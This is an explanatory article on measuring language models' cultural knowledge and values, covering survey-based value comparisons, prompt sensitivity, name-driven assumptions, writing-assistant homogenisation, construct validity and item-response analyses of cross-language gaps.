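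Users who choose a model by its average score can also end up with the wrong one. On the English translations, GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, but another model did better in 63 of the 91 languages. Many of those leads are probably small. Model rankings differed most from the overall ranking in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe, whose speakers have few other tests to consult.

A score for each country would help only where there are enough questions. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error with 20 questions is about nine percentage points, so a Nicaraguan score would be nearly useless. With 500 questions, the standard error would be under two points. At the rates that Romanou and colleagues offered contributors, 500 more exam questions from Nicaragua would cost about $300.

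## Comparing model answers and writing with people's

More exam questions would give a better measure of what a model knows about Nicaragua, but many things people discuss with chatbots have no right answer. For questions such as "How important is God in your life?", researchers compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. They also compare what models write with what people write.

### Turning a survey into a test

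Many of these studies use the World Values Survey. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

A researcher gives the model a survey question with its answer options and records the probability of each option. If the developer hides the probabilities, the researcher asks many times and counts the answers. Either way, the result is a distribution over the options, which a formula can compare with the distribution in each country. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

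D(P, Q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a question asking whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. The table merges the paper's answer categories into three. Sarvam-M is a model from an Indian company, and the last row shows a program that picks an option at random.

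| | Bad | Good | Refused | Distance from India | Distance from US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0 | 0.49 |
| United States | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Sarvam-M | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.18 | 0.48 |

For Sarvam-M and India, the average distribution is 63.5%, 27% and 9.5%. The two sums in the formula are 0.587 and 0.375. Half their total is 0.481, and its square root is 0.69.

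Sarvam-M is much closer to the United States than to India on this question. But the random program is the closest to India, because Indians were more divided than Americans. A short distance from a country can therefore mean that a model's answers are noisy. Sarvam-M doesn't match Americans very well either, since almost a fifth of them did not answer "bad".

### The first comparisons

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, which made it easier to compare models' answers with people's. It combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's international surveys with the distribution of answers in each country. When the researchers asked a model to represent a country, its answers still differed from that country's, according to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in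 Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) notes that such prompts could also lead the model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of the world's values and compared them with 107 countries. The map is based on ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, national pride, God and abortion. Principal component analysis reduces each country's average answers to two numbers. One runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. When given the same ten questions, the models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training data.

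### Newer models on the same map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, were on the self-expression side. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the position Tao and colleagues had reported.

But results varied widely around the average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from the same family, were about three units apart. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

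To compare the noise with the differences between models, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when only the random seed changes, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 testable pairs of model and question.

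A high ratio means that one run of a question isn't enough to reliably distinguish a model from the others. The models could still all share a bias. If every model gave nearly the same American answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio could be enormous.

The study could not place two models on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. The study therefore can't show whether training on Arabic text moved AceGPT's answers towards those of Arab countries.

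India is a better test of regional training because several developers have built models for it. Agarwal and colleagues compared six of these Indic models with six global ones. On the map, with questions in English, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indic models was. The researchers also used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and calculated

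tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

where similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. A score of −1 is fully American and +1 fully Indian. In the example about military rule, Sarvam-M scores (0.31 − 0.73) / 0.49, or −0.86. Over all 94 questions, its average was −0.22.

When asked in English, no Indic model leaned significantly towards India. Three leaned significantly towards the United States, and the other three showed almost no lean. Two of the models with almost no lean, Airavata and Gajendra, also did little better than chance on a separate test of etiquette, so their apparent neutrality may be noise. When asked in Hindi, two models leaned slightly towards India, by 7% and 4%.

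This is good evidence that these models don't reflect Indian opinion any better than global ones do, but weaker evidence against regional training in general. That is because the models are small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and several learned to follow instructions from English examples translated into Hindi. Training on a large amount of text that Indians wrote might have more effect.

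### Stating a view and predicting one

Wedgwood and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. They asked each question in the local language without naming the country, and then in three ways that named it: telling the model that the user was from the country, asking it to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would answer.

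The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey results, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and the models' answers to that baseline prompt were between 0.31 and 0.37 from the survey results. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
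|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. Prediction tests capability, or what the model knows about a country's opinions, while prompts that don't name a country come closer to testing propensity. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction reduced the distance by about a fifth. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, but the models still did badly on trust in institutions and on democracy.

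Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match the range of answers in a divided country. On military rule, for example, the best single answer for India is "good", which 47% of Indians did not give. The comparison between prompts is still fair because the answers from every prompt are measured against the same survey results.

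### The instability objection

The strongest criticism of these tests is that the answers depend too much on the format to count as a model's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using experiments on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied the format in two ways that should not affect the answers. They reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last, and they had the models reply with either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so a researcher's choice of format could matter more than a typical difference between countries.

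The models were no steadier when the questions didn't mention values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist version, and asked the models to rate them. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect, up to 0.77, and changing the number of points on the rating scale had the smallest, at most 0.09. Telling a model it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also changed its preferences. Changing the role isn't trivial, though, because a hiring manager and a career coach could reasonably want different things from a letter.

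Khan and colleagues also questioned whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They had the models answer a survey of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to authority, as people from 65 countries would. They then grouped the countries by the models' answers, first on all six dimensions and then on fewer. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than random groups would. The same was true of the human data, so this is a weakness of short surveys in general, including any ten-question survey used to call a model "American".

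The third target was steering, or prompting a model to adopt a particular country's perspective. The average distance between the steered models and the human data was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With automatically optimised prompts, it was still 1.94 times the distance between countries. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because the human figures in GlobalOpinionQA are national distributions. These average over many people, so they differ less than individual answers do, and one Brazilian's answers would also be far from the Brazilian average.

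Adding a neutral option can change whether a model appears to favor some countries over others. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose between them. In a final experiment, Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries.

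This doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning. Post-training may have taught it to stay neutral when it can, and a forced choice may reveal a preference that the neutral option conceals. Similarly, Wang and Suresh found that models that usually compared several countries gave mostly American answers when they had to pick one. But a forced choice can also turn a negligible difference into a ranking, so a study that reports only one format can't show which has happened. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and that others try to overturn the results, rather than dismissing surveys of models as worthless.

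Comparing answers one question at a time can also miss errors in how a model combines them. A model might match the share of people who call God very important and the share who accept abortion, yet pair the two answers in ways that few people do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier studies ignored such correlations and proposes a measure that includes them.

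### Forced choices and free answers

Researchers can avoid fixed answer options by letting models answer in their own words. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies that compared the two formats and reached different conclusions. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. As the example about military rule shows, random answers can look like agreement with a country where opinion is divided.

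Models often avoid taking a side when they can answer freely. *GYROval* mentions a small check of GPT-4 in which five of six free answers showed no clear preference. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore turns survey questions into everyday dilemmas that force a choice without asking about values directly. People's answers to the original questions predicted their choices in most of the dilemmas, so the dilemmas seem to measure much the same thing.

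Open-ended answers can reveal differences that fixed options miss. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, describe a study by Karinshak and colleagues that compared Chinese and American models this way. Each model reflected some of the values of its home country. This is hard to see on the map, where the Chinese models fall on the same side as the American ones.

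Studies with several different designs have found that models lean towards self-expression values in English, and that building a model for a region does not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people there. They have also found that models vary less from one culture to another than people do. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for every country sat close together near the middle of almost every scale, far from the real survey results.

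Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar lack of variety in free text. They asked people from 14 combinations of language and culture to write the morals of stories, and had models do the same. Human judges preferred the models' morals, which were similar in meaning to the human ones. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values, which a reader couldn't tell from a single moral.

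A model's exact coordinates and its nearest country are much less reliable. A small difference between two models is also much less reliable, unless it persists when the wording, order and format change.

### Names and wording as false signs of understanding

Researchers who study stories or articles have to decide which features of the text count as cultural. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The outputs were one-word completions, stories and news articles. An AI system picked out cultural markers in the stories and articles, such as apple pie, Monsieur Léon and the Moon Festival, and rated from 1 to 7 how relevant each marker was to the English, French and Chinese contexts.

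In all three languages, the markers were rated most relevant to that language's own context, 2.4 to 4.8 points above the average for the other two. On its own, this result could seem to show that the models adapt their stories to the reader's culture.

Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the source language from a marker alone, in three versions:

| Version of the marker | Classifier accuracy |
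|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Much of the difference between the texts was therefore in their wording and names. A model writing in Chinese will probably call a grandmother Li, whether or not anything else about her fits life in China. Researchers who count such names may mistake the ability to write in Chinese for cultural understanding.

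The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without human writing for comparison. Festivals and personal names are part of a culture, and a Chinese novelist's work would also be harder to recognise without them. The classifier test covers only a small part of the collection, 4,562 markers from 3,926 texts. The other 93% of the stories and articles contained no marker that met the study's criteria, so most of them may have been generic, as when OLMo-7B gave "chicken" as the food for neighbours from everywhere.

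A text can also be biased in how it explains events, which a list of names would miss. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) scored 280 conversations about the Middle East for patterns such as attributing conflicts there to religion or tribe but Western conflicts to institutions. On a scale from 0 to 3 (higher is worse), GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon3-7B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.18. These scores are only weak evidence because another language model assigned them and no independent human raters checked them.

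### What a name leads a model to presume

Users often tell a chatbot their names, and some chatbots store them. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how a user's name affects suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They began each conversation with "My name is" and one of 900 common first names from 30 countries. A judge model then labelled whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 300 answers.

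The researchers subtracted the share of answers that favoured a culture when the prompt contained no name:

effect of names = share favouring the culture with a name from it − share favouring it with no name

Without a name, the suggestions leaned towards Japan and India, much as the free choices in CROQ favoured Japan. Korean or Russian names raised the share of Korean or Russian suggestions from a Llama model by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect or a slightly negative one, perhaps because many names popular in those countries are also common elsewhere.

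Some users will like getting suggestions that match their names. But a woman with a Korean name may have grown up in Brazil and get Korean suggestions she didn't ask for. Tests of cultural knowledge can't detect this error, because the suggestions may be accurate about Korea. More accurate information about Korean food could even make the wrong guess more convincing.

Telling the model the user's country removes the need to guess, but the model may then bring up the country when it isn't relevant. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, took 100 prompts that had nothing to do with location and added each of 193 countries as the user's location. Llama 3.1 8B then mentioned the country in up to 31.7% of its answers, compared with 0.04% when it had no location. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was between 3.8% and 16.0%, depending on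 where in the prompt the location appeared. When the prompt placed the user in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B described time as "a tide in Kiribati". These mentions are mostly harmless, but a user who wants a general answer gets a local one.

### Writing with an AI's suggestions

A writing assistant can pass on a cultural default even when the user doesn't ask it anything. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

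GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. The first public figure it suggested to Indian participants was Western in all but one case, and none of them ended up writing about the first person suggested. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

To compare the texts, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. They also trained a classifier to tell Indian from American writers. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations.

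| Comparison of Indian and American texts | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% | 0.71 |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60% | 3.56 |

(The values of d for the classifier measure variation between repeated runs, not between people, so they are not comparable with the first one.)

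The email result suggests that the change went beyond dishes and festivals, since requests for leave rarely mention either. On text written with suggestions, the classifier did only slightly better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time.

Essays from two groups that use the same assistant will become more alike, so the researchers checked which group moved more towards the other. Indians with suggestions wrote more like Americans without them (d = 0.22), and Americans with suggestions wrote slightly more like Indians without them (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and so is the difference between them. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the essays came from only 118 people. A larger shift among Indians is plausible given what GPT-4o suggested, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it supports the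 general loss of variety.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, with no significant difference between the two reductions. They report greater efficiency gains for Americans, but this is true only of the speed gained per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions, which automatically lowers their gain per suggestion.

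The loss of detail is easier to see in the texts themselves. Indians who wrote about Diwali without a model's suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Texts written with suggestions more often described family gatherings, sweets and a time of happiness and warmth. These descriptions are accurate, and the same model might answer every exam question about Diwali correctly. Accuracy scores therefore don't measure the harm, which is that people's accounts of their own lives become vaguer and more alike.

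Using an Indian model did little to change this. *Fluent but Foreign* describes a similar experiment with 115 Indians, some of whom saw suggestions from Sarvam-M. The groups without AI and with GPT-4o are the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment, so the two studies may share participants. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to unassisted Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o, with similarity scores of 0.575 and 0.559.

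When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions named Indian foods, festivals or people. But the descriptions were still generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story", and the essays became no more like unassisted Indian writing. A test that only counted Indian dishes would have missed these problems.

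## Separating cultural knowledge from language skill in a score

An exam in Yoruba may measure how well a model reads Yoruba more than what it knows, just as a count of Indian dishes is a poor measure of how well a model writes about India. Psychologists call the quality a test is meant to measure a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures it. Nobody can observe a construct such as "knowledge of Japanese culture" directly, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. Two tests of Japanese customs should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and they should agree less with an algebra test than with each other (discriminant validity). If all three tests produce the same ranking, the customs tests may be measuring something more general.

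Most benchmark makers don't provide evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They were selected from 46,114 papers by a keyword search, then a language model, then 29 expert reviewers. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

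Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The counts are also approximate, because when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Correlated scores and general competence

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which gives some support to developers who treat a high average as a sign of general competence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

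A *latent factor model* explains such correlations with a small number of unobserved quantities:

x = Lf + e

In this equation, x lists a model's test scores, f lists the model's values on the hidden factors, L contains the weight of each factor in each test, and e is the error specific to each test. In the simplest version that Kearns fitted, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Two earlier studies had found similar patterns, with average correlations of 0.56 among 29 models and 0.73 among 591. Ilić and Gignac, who ran the larger study, called their dominant factor "artificial general ability".

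Kearns thinks the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In his preferred factor model, which includes size and replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, no factor dominates, and the three largest explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the S-shaped curves alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor had already disappeared before he added size. A correlation of 0.48 is also substantial. Even if the factor does follow size, larger models may really be more competent. The tests clearly have something in common, but a factor model can't show what it is.

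None of those puzzles tests knowledge of Ghana or Peru. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that scores on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder English exam. They calculated this from three models, each run with and without extended reasoning and counted as two.

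A shared ability would produce this correlation, but so would shared sources. Many facts in local exams, such as major historical events, also appear in English encyclopedias and textbooks. A model trained on more of that text would do better on both exams, even if it had learned nothing about a place beyond what English sources contain. The two explanations make different predictions about which tests should correlate:

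| Pair of tests | If models have a general ability | If the tests share sources |
|---|---|---|
| American history and world history, both from English textbooks | high | high |
| American history and facts recorded only in Nepali | high | low |
| Two sets of facts recorded only in Nepali | high | high |

Only the middle row separates the two explanations, and only if the models have seen similar amounts of Nepali text. Otherwise, the correlation there would also be high because richer developers buy more of everything. The best data would come from models trained from scratch on the same Nepali text and varying amounts of English. If more English text raised scores on facts recorded only in Nepali, that would be strong evidence for a general ability. The closest existing evidence favours the explanation based on sources. Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese culture correlated with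 the computing used on Japanese text, while scores on translated mathematics correlated with total computing.

Correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on American questions and 40, 50 and 60 on Ghanaian ones. The correlation is perfect, yet every model scores 30 points lower on the Ghanaian questions. Proving that the scores reflect a general ability would help someone in Accra choose between models, but it would not show that the best one is good enough.

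### Two kinds of question in two languages

A low score on questions about Ghana or Nepal doesn't identify the cause. If a model does worse on questions about Nepal in Nepali than in English translation, it may read Nepali badly, or it may have learned about Nepal mainly from English text. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking two kinds of question in two languages.

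The study tested 79 models in 13 locales, each with its own language. The culturally agnostic questions were the 2,058 labeled as such in Global MMLU. The culturally specific questions came from local benchmarks and ranged in number from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Prompts for the specific questions named the country, so the study measures whether models can answer questions about a given culture, not which culture they assume by default.

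Percentages are awkward for this comparison because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore used *item response theory*, which places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest form, with one parameter per question, the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is again the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and σ the S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step (0.75) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41).

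Each model gets a separate ability for each kind of question in each language. Zhang and colleagues assume that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so b cancels when they subtract one ability from the other. They define three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ(agnostic, local language) − θ(agnostic, English)

LocalGap = θ(specific, local language) − θ(specific, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

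The first is meant to measure language skill alone. The second also includes any advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting the first from the second should leave only that advantage. The table shows the averages, with languages grouped by how much digital text and other resources they have.

| Languages, from fewest resources to most | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
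|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

(Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

For Telugu and Nepali, −0.27 minus −1.22 gives +0.95. The models did slightly worse when asked about these cultures in the local language, but much less so than their weakness on neutral questions would predict. A gap of −1.22 is large. It turns an 80% chance of a right answer into 54%, and a 50% chance into about 23%. (With four options, 23% is below the score for blind guessing, which this formula ignores.)

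The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and favoured English for every combination of model and language in the main comparison, while the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can usually access knowledge of a culture more easily through its own language, but that poor language skill often hides this in the raw scores. The four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties and answered most of the specific questions better in the local language.

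KnowledgeGap also varied with a model's region of origin. Chinese models averaged 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. In Arabic, two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged 1.25, compared with 0.65 for the others, and in French, three French models averaged 1.05, compared with 0.75. Two models built for European languages in general averaged 0.64, the same as the others.

Further training on one language seems mainly to improve skill in that language. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all had a smaller English advantage on agnostic questions than general models. Their KnowledgeGap was higher than general models' in Greek and Polish but slightly lower in Persian and Arabic.

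### Translation in opposite directions

The two sets of questions started out in different languages. The agnostic questions were written in English, so the local-language versions are translations. The specific questions were mostly written in the local language, so there the English versions are the translations. A bad translation usually makes a question harder. If translation costs *t* on the agnostic questions and *u* on the specific ones, then

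measured KnowledgeGap = true KnowledgeGap + t + u

Both losses raise the result. The first makes models look worse at the local language than they are, and the second makes English look like a worse way to ask about the culture.

Zhang and colleagues deal with half of this problem. Native speakers rated the English translations of the specific questions, and only those with the top rating stayed in the test. The share with the lowest rating ranged from 0% (Telugu) to 7% (Nepali). The agnostic questions got no such check, although many of the Global MMLU translations are partly or entirely machine-translated. The paper's stated limitations don't mention that the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions.

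Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, give an idea of the size of *t*. They had language models mark errors in machine translations of MMLU and two other tests into European languages, then compared accuracy on translations with and without errors, holding constant whether a model had solved the English original. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on translations with errors. By GPT-5.2's count, 63% of the translated observations involved at least one error, which implies an overall loss of 4.3 points. For a model that would otherwise score 70%, that is about 0.2 in log-odds, or between a fifth and a third of the KnowledgeGaps in the table. Losses in Nepali or Telugu could well be larger.

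Human translation doesn't remove the problem. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. On the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this gap to mistranslated questions and a marking program that misread French number formats. After the researchers fixed both, the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. Their method may overstate the improvement, because they retranslated the questions that most strong models had failed and then checked that models could solve the new versions. Still, a researcher who trusted the original scores would have underestimated GPT-5's ability in French.

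A fairer design would translate both kinds of question in the same direction, as INCLUDE-2.0 does by starting with all its questions in the local language. In log-odds, Gemini 3.5 Flash's published scores are higher in the original language by 0.33 on questions with the same answer everywhere, 0.35 on widely documented regional facts and 0.56 on facts found mainly in local sources. Compared with questions that have the same answer everywhere, the local language's advantage is 0.23 larger on locally sourced facts and almost the same on widely documented ones. This supports Zhang and colleagues on the direction of the effect but suggests that it is smaller than they report. These results come from only one model, and the two studies use different questions and languages.

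In the same data, the model did better in the local language even on culturally neutral questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues found an English advantage on such questions everywhere. Part of what they count as skill in English may therefore be the benefit of reading a question in its original language.

Guessing can also create a false KnowledgeGap. Suppose the local language affects a model only through a penalty of 1.22 on every question, and the model guesses among four options when it doesn't know the answer. If the specific questions are two units harder than the agnostic ones, accuracy falls from 86% to 68% on the agnostic questions and from 53% to 36% on the specific ones, where correct guesses offset more of the penalty. The one-parameter formula then gives gaps of −1.10 and −0.69, and so a KnowledgeGap of +0.41 when the true value is zero. If the specific questions were easier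 than the agnostic ones, the false KnowledgeGap would be negative.

The subtraction also works only if poor language skill lowers scores equally on both kinds of question. This is probably not true for Arabic, because models tested on CAMeL-2 had more trouble with Arab names in Arabic than in English. An extra loss of this kind would make the measured KnowledgeGap too small.

Finally, the 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same questions. With 73 specific questions in Japanese and 75 in Polish, an unlucky selection would shift every model's result at once. Correcting that would require more questions rather than more models.

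### How the language of a question changes the answer

Exam questions show whether an answer becomes more accurate in another language, but with open questions, the advice can also change. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. They based the requests on real chatbot conversations and left out any mention of a culture. They asked five small and mid-sized models each question ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese, and another model scored the answers out of five.

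All five models gave their best answers in English and consistently worse ones in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili. To check whether the judge simply preferred English, Jain and Chopra swapped the languages of some answers. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the difference seems to come from the content of the answers.

They then translated all the answers into English and had the judge assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the language of the question. This suggests that models treat language as a clue to where the user lives, even when the question is about something like running a business. The evidence would be stronger if the judge could have labelled an answer neutral. Instead, it had to assign even generic advice to one of six categories: English or Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin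 American, and Jewish.

Jain and Chopra also translated over 750 questions from CulturalBench and gave them to one model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about a given country varied significantly with the language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy too, but by a similar amount for each string. Ordinary sensitivity to the prompt therefore does not explain the variation between languages.

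Switching the language of a question can therefore change at least three things: how well the model understands it, which facts it can recall and which country it assumes. Zhang and colleagues named the country in their specific questions to hold that assumption constant. Jain and Chopra didn't fix the country in their advice questions, so their quality scores can't separate the effect of weaker Hindi from that of different assumptions about the user.

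Skorobogat and colleagues found that models that reason before answering nearly always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. Zhang and colleagues had their models answer without written reasoning, so the advantage they found may be different when a model translates a Nepali question into English before reasoning about it.

### Finding questions that favour one group

Both the gaps and the averages pool many questions, but educational testers have a method for checking questions one at a time. A question shows *differential item functioning* if test takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right. The groups could be American and Korean models, or the same models working in two languages.

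In this invented example, a researcher picks two questions from an exam, sorts American and Korean models into bands by their score on the other questions, and counts how many models in each band got the two right.

| Score on the rest of the exam | Algebra: American models | Algebra: Korean models | American warranty law: American models | American warranty law: Korean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
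| about 50% | 40% | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| about 80% | 75% | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The algebra question is equally hard for both groups. American models have an advantage of 1.3 in log-odds on the law question in both bands, so that question is effectively harder for Korean models. Comparing averages could not show this, because one group might just be better overall.

The method is partly circular, because the researcher uses the exam itself to decide which models are equally able. If most of the exam favoured American models, a strong Korean model would look average, and a fair algebra question would then seem to favour Korean models. Testers therefore match the groups on *anchor* questions that they have reason to think are fair. Because MMLU is so American, its anchors need to come from its culturally agnostic part.

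In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the method to translations. They gave about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters a sample of Global MMLU in seven languages and MGSM in 11. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. For each remaining question, they checked whether it was easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language.

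On average, 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU questions shifted significantly in difficulty, and in Swahili 69% did. Across all the questions Dhar and colleagues checked, the average shift was 1.50, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 18%. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' assumption of equal difficulty, at least for individual questions. Their averages could still be valid if as many questions became easier as became harder. The figures from Dhar and colleagues don't show whether that happened, because they give the size of the shifts but not the direction.

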